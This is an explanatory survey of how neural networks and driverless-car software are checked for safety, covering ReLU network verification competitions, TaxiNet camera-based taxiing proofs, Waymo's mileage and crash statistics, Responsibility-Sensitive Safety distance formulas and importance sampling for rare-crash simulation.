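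Reluplex calculates in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and kept it small, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct proof.

They also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it is as hard as 3-SAT. The proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the three parts of a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute whether the clause holds:

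$$y = 1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\big).$$

This gives 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all $m$ clauses, and its output can reach $m$ only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A few more units force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also be a fast method for solving 3-SAT. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 is too slow in practice to be such a method.

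### What the tools can prove now

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared tools every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

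The ACAS Xu networks and the ten requirements of 2017 now make up one of the easier benchmarks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. One of the tools, PyRAT, took about two seconds or less on many instances. Both the hardware and the methods are much faster than in 2017.

A tool called α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. The following results combine that report with Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

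| Networks | Parameters | Time limit in 2026 | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 175 | 177 |
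| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 125 | 123 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 43 | 36 |

Many benchmarks select their images at random, so small differences between the years mean little.

In 2021 Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions of parameters generally too large to verify. Some properties can now be verified for VGGNet16, which has 138 million. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their instances unsolved. Transformers contain functions that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines. The benchmark's designers also removed instances that simple methods could prove, so the unsolved share would be smaller for ordinary images.

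What matters most is how much a property covers. Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, which means that the network $N$ gives the same answer for every image close to a particular image $x$:

$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \leq \epsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i, \text{ then } N(x') = N(x).$$

For the vision transformers, $\epsilon$ is 1/255, so each colour value may change by at most one step on a scale of 255. Fog or a shadow changes many pixels by far more than that. A proof for VGGNet16 covers only images almost identical to a single photograph and doesn't show that the network recognises anything in a new one.

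The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger regions, which is possible because those networks have only five inputs. If the bounds are too loose, a tool can halve the range of every input and try again on the 32 smaller regions. Doing the same for VGGNet16 would give $2^{150{,}528}$ regions.

The traffic-sign results are discouraging for anyone hoping to prove that a driverless car recognises signs. In both years, α,β-CROWN solved instances only by finding counterexamples, which are small changes to an image that made the network misread a sign. No tool proved any instance robust in 2026. The networks tested were binary, with most weights restricted to two values to save computing power, so other sign-recognition networks might do better.

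### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can contain bugs. In 2025 a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. When the organisers allowed a rounding error of one millionth in checking other tools' counterexamples, 19 of those proofs turned out to be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded differently.

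The organisers changed the rules for 2026, but tools still made mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer instances, although it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. Its vision transformer result is hard to judge because the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers.

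One benchmark tests for such faults directly by turning 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. A deliberately simple tool got 14 of the 100 instances wrong. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, as theorem provers already do.

Such independent checks matter more as AI systems write verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to create the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 instances, and Ladner and colleagues do not list it among the tools with incorrect results.

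### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu requirements concerns one advisory at one moment, and none requires that the aircraft stay apart. The network may correctly advise "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left, but whether the turn prevents a collision depends on how fast the aircraft turns and what the network advises next. Each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks produces the next one. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved, to show that following the advisories avoids collisions.

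A proof about the whole encounter has to include the aircraft's motion. This is called closed-loop verification, because the network's output changes the aircraft's position, which in turn changes the network's next input. If $X_k$ is the set of states the aircraft may be in after $k$ steps, the next set is

$$X_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, N(x)) : x \in X_k \,\},$$

where $f$ describes how the aircraft moves in one step. A tool cannot usually compute this set exactly, so it computes a slightly larger one. The excess accumulates. If each step makes the set 5 per cent too wide, it is more than eleven times too wide after 50 steps, and probably includes collisions that cannot happen.

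*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a friendly competition for closed-loop tools. One of its 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is a simplified ACAS X that issues a climb or descent advisory every second. It uses nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with only 100 hidden units each. But if a network advises climbing for some positions in a set and descending for others, the tool has to follow both branches. Nine possible advisories could produce as many as $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences in ten seconds. The pilot's choice of acceleration adds further branches.

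Closed-loop problems remain small for this reason. In another benchmark, the tools have to prove that a network with five layers of 20 units keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. One of the tools, CORA, first simulates random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA confirms the failure with a rigorous calculation. It attempts a proof only if it finds no such run.

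Researchers can also prove an invariant, as with the braking monitor, instead of following the motion step by step. They look for a set of safe states that the system cannot leave in a single step. Since the proof covers only one step, an ordinary network verifier can check it. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances of this type, proving six and refuting six. It also settled all 80 instances of a related stability property for a small simulated quadcopter, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. Another neural network, trained to imitate the real equations, supplied the quadcopter's physics, so those proofs apply to the imitation.

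### TaxiNet and the missing description of images

Boeing developed an experimental system called TaxiNet that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A controller then steers to reduce both errors.

Suppose the aircraft is at a distance $p$ from the centreline with a heading error $\theta$. Let $e$ stand for everything else that affects the image, such as sunlight, clouds, tyre marks and dirt on the lens. The network's estimate of the distance is then

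$$\hat{p} = N(C(p, \theta, e)),$$

where $C$ is the function that turns the scene into an image. Engineers would like to prove that $\hat{p}$ is always close to $p$. They know every weight in $N$, but they have no formula for $C$.

ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe the relevant encounters by giving a range for each. Giving a range for each pixel of a camera image would be useless. A colour image of 200 by 360 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about $10^{520{,}000}$ possible images. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera on a runway would record, and they have no right answer because they do not correspond to any position of the aircraft.

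Small changes to known photographs don't cover all the images a system might encounter, since they leave out the same runway at dusk or after rain. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model that range of images mathematically. Researchers have therefore replaced $C$ with a second neural network, a table of error rates or a flight simulator.

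### Replacing the camera with a network

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network. In this kind of network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images. Training them against each other improves both. The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ that stand for all other variation in the scene, and learns to produce a plausible image for that position.

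Joining the generator $G$ to the original network gives

$$\hat{p} = N(G(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)).$$

This single network has four inputs instead of 216,000, so engineers can verify it much as they verify ACAS Xu. The 2021 study then verified the closed-loop behaviour of the taxiing system.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes two simplifications needed to make the proof manageable. The researchers reduced the colour images to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. They also replaced their original image generator, a network trained to imitate a camera, with a smaller network that imitated the generator. The proof therefore covers the controller only when it receives the coarse images that the smaller network produces.

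Computing power is no longer the main obstacle for a system of this size. The 2026 competition included a version of the combined network with about 200,000 parameters. Each of its 60 instances required tools to determine whether the network stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula over a small range of positions, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ between $-0.8$ and $0.8$. Nine tools solved all 60. In a similar benchmark for cars, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools solved 20 of its 21 instances.

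All these proofs assume that the generator can produce every image that matters. For each position of the aircraft, it can vary the scene only through $z_1$ and $z_2$. If no values of these two variables produce a long shadow across the centreline, the proofs do not cover that shadow. Proving more properties of the same combined network would not reveal the omission, so engineers have to compare the generator's images with images from the real camera.

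### Replacing the images with error rates

Engineers can also leave images out of the model. They run the network on a large set of test images with known positions and count how often it confuses one position with another. They enter these error rates into a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway. The method works for a network of any size because the model checker uses only the error rates, not the network itself.

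A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the aircraft is either at the centre or near the edge, and the network misreads its position in 2 per cent of steps. A correct reading brings the aircraft back to the centre. A wrong one moves it from the centre to the edge, or from the edge off the runway. Let $c_k$ and $d_k$ be the probabilities of leaving the runway within $k$ steps from the centre and from the edge. Then

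$$c_k = 0.98\,c_{k-1} + 0.02\,d_{k-1}, \qquad d_k = 0.98\,c_{k-1} + 0.02,$$

with $c_0 = d_0 = 0$. Starting from the centre, the aircraft has a 3.8 per cent chance of leaving the runway within 100 steps.

The calculation is exact, but it assumes that each error is independent of the last. Camera errors often aren't independent, because a shadow that misleads the network in one image is probably still there in the next. If errors always came in pairs but still affected 2 per cent of steps on average, every pair would take the aircraft off the runway, and the chance of this happening within 100 steps would rise to about 63 per cent. The model checker could handle this too, but only if someone had noticed the pattern and included it in the model.

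The error rates also have to match the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. If the test images come mostly from sunny mornings, the calculated risk may not apply at other times of day or in other weather.

### Searching a flight simulator

A flight simulator can draw the runway from any position and in many kinds of light and weather. It is far too complex for a prover to analyze, but a search program only needs to run it, so falsification is possible without a formula for $C$.

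Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, introduced a toolkit for such searches. The user defines the conditions that may vary and writes the requirement in temporal logic, the notation with "always" and "eventually". For TaxiNet, the requirement might be that the aircraft always stays within a distance $d$ of the centreline. For each run, a program computes

$$\rho = \min_t \big(d - |p(t)|\big),$$

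the smallest margin at any time $t$. If $d$ is 2.5 metres and the aircraft strays at most 1.9 metres, $\rho$ is 0.6. If it strays 2.9 metres, $\rho$ is $-0.4$ and the run is a failure. These margins guide the search, which works on the complete loop: the simulator draws an image, the network estimates the position, the controller steers and the simulator moves the aircraft.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied the toolkit to Boeing's system. They searched for conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline, and found some in which it left the runway. They then sorted the failures into types and ran specialised tests to confirm the cause of each. The search alone doesn't identify causes, because a failing run may combine low sun, cloud and an awkward starting position. Engineers need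 to know which of these misled the network before they can choose suitable training images.

Fremont and colleagues then used what they had learned to retrain the network, which eliminated several types of failure and improved the system's overall performance. None of the proofs about ACAS Xu was used to repair a network in this way, although a counterexample from a prover can also be used for retraining.

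Retraining changes weights throughout the network, so it can introduce new failures in conditions that used to be safe. Engineers have to repeat the search afterwards and include conditions not used for training. The search also assumes that simulated images affect the network in the same way as real ones, and that the user has chosen the right conditions to vary. For example, it will not test the effect of dirt on the lens unless someone has thought to include it.

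Engineers can use the simulator to look for gaps in the other two methods. When a search finds an image that misleads the network, they can check whether the generator can produce anything like it. If it can't, the proof does not cover that failure. They can also measure whether errors in simulated runs come singly or in clusters, and correct the probabilities in the model checker. An effect that the simulator also lacks will show up only in images from a real camera.

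## Waymo's driverless cars: road miles, simulated miles and crashes replayed

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By its own count, they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Boeing's TaxiNet was an experiment and has no such record. Waymo can compare its simulations with years of real traffic, but it still depends on simulation to decide whether new software is ready.

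### How many miles are enough

Suppose a car has a fatal crash with probability $r$ in each mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-rn}$ when $r$ is small. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $r$ must drive so far that a car with rate $r$ would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

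$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. The answer is 275 million miles without a death. They also worked out the distance for more demanding questions:

| What the test should show about deaths | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
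|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 500 years |

The second figure is so large because testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to know the rate that precisely. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to answer the simplest question.

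Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made much the same argument about flight software in the early 1990s. Aviation standards call for roughly $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, according to Sifakis (2018) in *System Design in the Era of IoT*. At that rate, the formula gives 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on a single test computer. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and testers would need just as long to establish that.

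Waymo's cars probably passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. But the formula requires a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. With one death, the condition becomes

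$$e^{-rn}(1 + rn) = 0.05,$$

which gives $n \approx 4.74/r$, or 435 million miles. With two deaths it is 578 million. It may seem harsh to count a crash in which the Waymo was standing still, but the national rate also includes every death, whoever was to blame.

(Kalra and Paddock's longer distances rely on the normal distribution. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes and proposes a method for up to ten fatal ones.)

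At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

### Old miles, new software

Even if Waymo's cars had driven enough miles, the results would apply to software that Waymo has since partly replaced. The 271.3 million miles cover many releases, which Waymo pools because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each release would drive about 17 million miles, at a rate of 50 million miles a quarter. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate.

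Each update leaves some of the driver unchanged, so some of the earlier evidence surely still applies, but it is hard to decide how much. Aviation largely avoids this problem by freezing the design, which a company that keeps improving its cars' software can't do. Sifakis describes aircraft manufacturers who buy enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, because the certificate covers only the hardware and software they originally tested.

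Waymo's road miles also come from particular places, so doubling the mileage in Phoenix would provide little evidence of how the cars handle black ice in Boston. None of the cities in Waymo's figures has much snow, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Regulators want some evidence before the cars reach the public, and the United Nations rules of 2026 set conditions for accepting evidence from simulation. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and recommended other methods, including simulation, though they expected some uncertainty to remain with any method.

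### A following distance with a proof

The alternative is to prove that a car drives by safe rules. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The simplest rule sets the distance between two cars in the same lane.

Let the rear car travel at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as any car can, at a rate $b_{\max}$, and stops after $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$. The rear car needs a time $\rho$ to respond and may be accelerating at up to $a$ until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

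$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the same as in the braking monitor for a stationary obstacle. The last term gives credit for the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the cars cannot touch earlier and then separate. The front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, so once it is the slower of the two, it remains slower until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars are stationary, so if there is room between them then, they never touched.

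For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the required gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 metres per second squared, 13 metres would be enough.

A car will sometimes end up too close, for example when another car cuts in. RSS calls this a dangerous situation and prescribes a proper response, in this case braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time is over. If the gap was safe until the dangerous situation began, the formula guarantees that this response is sufficient. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for two cars approaching head-on in one lane. In the head-on case, both cars may accelerate during the response time and both must then brake, so with the same numbers they need a gap of about 131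 metres.

According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, not that it will never be in one. For example, a car that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light has still fully complied with RSS.

Like the proof of the braking monitor, this one takes the braking rates as given. Cautious values again have a drawback, because a car that leaves very long gaps in city traffic encourages other drivers to cut in, which puts it back in a dangerous situation.

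The assumption about perception is the more serious one, as it was for the monitor. Clustered errors were more dangerous than isolated ones in the TaxiNet example, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain why the same is true of braking. After one missed detection the car can brake slightly harder, but after a long run of them it may be too close to compensate. For the two cars at 20 metres per second, two seconds of missed detections would lengthen the response time to 2.5 seconds and the required gap to 109 metres.

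Having several kinds of sensor makes a long run of misses less likely, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls them indispensable. Engineers have to measure how likely such a run is, on the road or in a simulator that reproduces the sensors.

### Replaying a drive

Waymo bases its case for releasing software on hazard analysis, simulation and road driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor driving gives enough information on its own for a confident decision.

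Much of the simulation starts from recorded drives. When a safety driver takes control during a test, engineers want to know whether the car would have crashed otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how they simulate what the car would have done. They start the software with the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover and feed it the recorded sensor data. A program then checks whether the simulated car ever occupies the same place as another road user in the recording.

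The people in a recording cannot react to the simulated car. Suppose the safety driver swerved but the software would have braked. In the replay, the car behind follows its recorded path and may drive through the simulated Waymo, although its driver would have seen the brake lights and slowed down. In such cases engineers replace the recorded road user with a model of human behaviour. The result then depends on how quickly the model brakes. If it reacts faster than real drivers do, the replay will miss some crashes.

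Waymo also replays ordinary driving with new software, in what it calls simulated deployments, to estimate how often its cars would collide. It then compares the estimate with human crash rates. The simulated deployments cover billions of miles, but most of them are uneventful because the original drives were.

Waymo has a separate collection of thousands of emergency scenarios in which a car must brake or swerve hard. Engineers take them from crash databases, studies of human driving and Waymo's own tests. They vary the details of some, such as the moment a pedestrian steps out, and build others entirely by computer. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that staging so many tests on a track for every release would take too long. To estimate a crash rate from the pass rate on these chosen scenarios, engineers must weight each one by how often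 it occurs, as in importance sampling.

The same paper criticises simulators that ignore perception or merely apply a correction factor to the final result. Software that is given the exact position of a pedestrian behind a parked van can react sooner than software that has to wait until a sensor detects them. Waymo's simulator therefore imitates the sensors' range, field of view and delays.

In 2026 Waymo announced a generative world model, a neural network based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces artificial camera images and matching readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can use it to create scenes that the cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado, whereas replay can only start from something that happened. As with the image generator in the TaxiNet proofs, engineers have to compare the model's output with real recordings, because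 a simulated snowstorm may look convincing to a person even if its lidar readings differ from those that real snow would cause.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo published its most detailed simulation results in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). The study tested the company's software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where its taxis operated.

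Waymo's researchers identified all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 92. They excluded crashes that happened on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, happened in places without a suitable map, or involved vehicles unlike Waymo's, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results or why.

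In each crash, the researchers distinguished the initiator, who first did something unexpected, from the responder, who had to react. For example, a driver who turns left across oncoming traffic is the initiator, and the oncoming driver is the responder. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, running it 52 times as the initiator and 39 times as the responder.

When the researchers replaced the original driver with Waymo's software, they calculated where the Waymo had to start so that the two cars would meet if neither reacted. The test would otherwise have been too easy. If the original driver was going 20 miles per hour over the limit, for example, software that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. They started the Waymo well before the other vehicle came within sensor range and let the software drive normally. The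 simulated other driver never tried to avoid the crash, even if the real one had. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Type of crash | Avoided as initiator | Avoided as responder | Less severe as responder | Unchanged as responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | – | – | – |
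| Front to rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52 of 52** | **32 of 39** | **4** | **3** |

In the three unchanged crashes, another car hit the Waymo from behind. In the four less severe ones, a vehicle turned left in front of it at the last moment. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 per cent in one of these, but only from 48 to 37 per cent in another.

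The perfect score as initiator is limited evidence of safety. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, and Waymo designs its software not to do these things. The software did not repeat the human mistakes, but human crashes contain no examples of mistakes that only software would make. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such faults to other tests. There were also only 52 runs. Even if they were a random sample of situations, that many successes would be consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent.

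The responder results are a harder test, and in 20 of the 32 avoided crashes the software did not need to brake or swerve hard. The human drivers may have been distracted, but the reconstructions may also have made the crashes too easy to avoid. They mostly left out other traffic, which could have blocked the sensors' view or the car's escape route. Each reconstruction was a single version of events, and some intersection crashes were so close that slightly different speeds could have changed the outcome. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level, and every road was dry.

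The comparison was also with drivers who had crashed. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared the software with a model of an unimpaired driver watching the road. In 16 conflicts, the model avoided ten crashes, made five less severe and failed to improve one. It removed 84 per cent of the serious injury risk, while Waymo's software removed 93 per cent. The software's advantage over an attentive driver is therefore much smaller than its advantage over the drivers who crashed, and it is based on very few cases.

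### The record on the road

Waymo's latest figures compare its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the distance they had driven by June 2026. By Waymo's count they had three, or 95 per cent fewer. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

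The most recent of these comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, also by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results, including 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The company's newer figures by crash type can be set beside the Chandler runs:

| Type of crash | Chandler simulations avoided, both roles | Reduction in injury crashes on the road, to June 2026 |
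|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% |
| Front to rear | 2 of 5 | 48% |

One column counts deaths in reconstructed crashes and the other compares rates of mostly minor injuries, but the pattern is similar. The software does very well at intersections, where it can obey the signals and watch for people who ignore them, and does worst when another vehicle approaches from behind. This similarity is only modest support for the simulations, since any simulator would predict that a stationary car cannot avoid being hit from behind.

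Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, though federal rules require it to report the crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This excluded many trivial incidents, but they still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

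Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. This finding agrees with the Chandler results and does not depend on how Waymo classified the crashes.

The benefit also varied by place. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more crashes in Austin, where the sample was small. A company that used its Phoenix record to estimate its performance in San Francisco would have been much too optimistic.

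### Towed trucks and school buses

In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo changed the software and filed its first recall in February 2024. The $3/r$ formula assumes that crashes are independent, and these two hardly were, because every car in the fleet had the same fault. A fleet with such a fault may drive millions of miles without meeting a badly towed truck, and then fail every time it meets one.

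Waymo issued another recall in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, many of them in Austin, when children might have been crossing. Almost none of these incidents would appear in crash statistics, because passing a bus illegally usually hurts nobody. Waymo's figures for Austin show no crashes with serious injuries. Testers could have found the behaviour in simulation without waiting for a child to be hit, but only if the simulation included a stopped school bus and checked for traffic violations as well as collisions.

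Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that such incidents receive too much attention, because what matters is whether driverless cars make fewer and less deadly mistakes than people. This is a fair public health argument, and the injury figures support it. But a recall is still valuable evidence for engineers, because it identifies a situation that they left out of their tests or judged wrongly.

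The road record therefore supports the general prediction that Waymo's software avoids most of the crashes people cause, at least in the cities where it has driven. It cannot yet support the prediction about deaths, which was the reason for reconstructing fatal crashes. It also cannot show that the simulator is accurate for snow, or for a software release that has not yet been driven on public roads.

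A more direct test would be to publish the crash rate that simulation predicts for each release before it goes into service, then compare it with the actual rate. Outsiders could then see whether the errors were small and whether the predictions were always too high or always too low. Waymo's downloadable data files contain miles, crashes and human benchmarks, but no such predictions.

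## The Michigan driving test: how simulation makes rare crashes frequent

Simulated miles are much cheaper than road miles, but crashes are just as rare in them if the simulated traffic is realistic. Researchers at the University of Michigan have developed a way to spend less computing time on uneventful driving. Their simulated drivers make dangerous moves far more often than real drivers do, and the researchers then correct for this to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. In their best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2023, a real car drove around a test track among virtual vehicles.

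### How many random runs are enough

Suppose each run of a plain Monte Carlo simulation ends in a crash with probability $P_{\text{fail}}$. In $n$ runs a tester can expect $nP_{\text{fail}}$ crashes, give or take about $\sqrt{nP_{\text{fail}}}$ through chance. The relative error is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{nP_{\text{fail}}}}{nP_{\text{fail}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

A tester who observes 100 crashes has about a two-in-three chance of estimating the crash rate to within 10 per cent of its true value. If one run in a million ends in a crash, observing that many takes about 100 million runs, or more than three years on a computer that finishes one run per second. For 95 per cent confidence in the same margin, the tester needs about 384 million runs.

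A car that is ten times safer needs ten times as many runs, and each new software release needs a new set. (The zero-failure formula for road miles requires less testing, but it only shows that the rate is below some limit.)

### Weighting each crash

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing runs from a more dangerous distribution. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of run $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ changes nothing, so

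$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x I(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x).$$

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from $q$, in which each crash counts as $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. If the altered simulation makes a crash 10,000 times as likely as it really is, that crash counts as one ten-thousandth.

For example, suppose that in ordinary traffic another driver runs a red light in one run out of 100,000, and that one in ten of these violations leads to a crash with the car under test. The true crash rate is one in a million. In the altered simulation, the other driver runs the light in one run out of ten, so 1 per cent of all runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of $0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001$, and the estimate comes out right:

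$$0.01 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-6}.$$

In 10,000 runs the tester sees about 100 crashes, which is enough for an error of 10 per cent. Plain simulation needs 10,000 times as many runs.

The weights can correct only for crashes that the altered simulation produces. Suppose that in one run out of a million, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the car hits them. This second type of crash is as common as the first, so the true crash rate is two in a million. But the altered simulation makes only red-light violations more frequent, so a test of 10,000 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of including a pedestrian crash. The other 99 per cent of tests give an estimate of around one in a million, half the true rate. The tester gets no warning, because the error estimated from the 100 red-light crashes is still 10 per cent.

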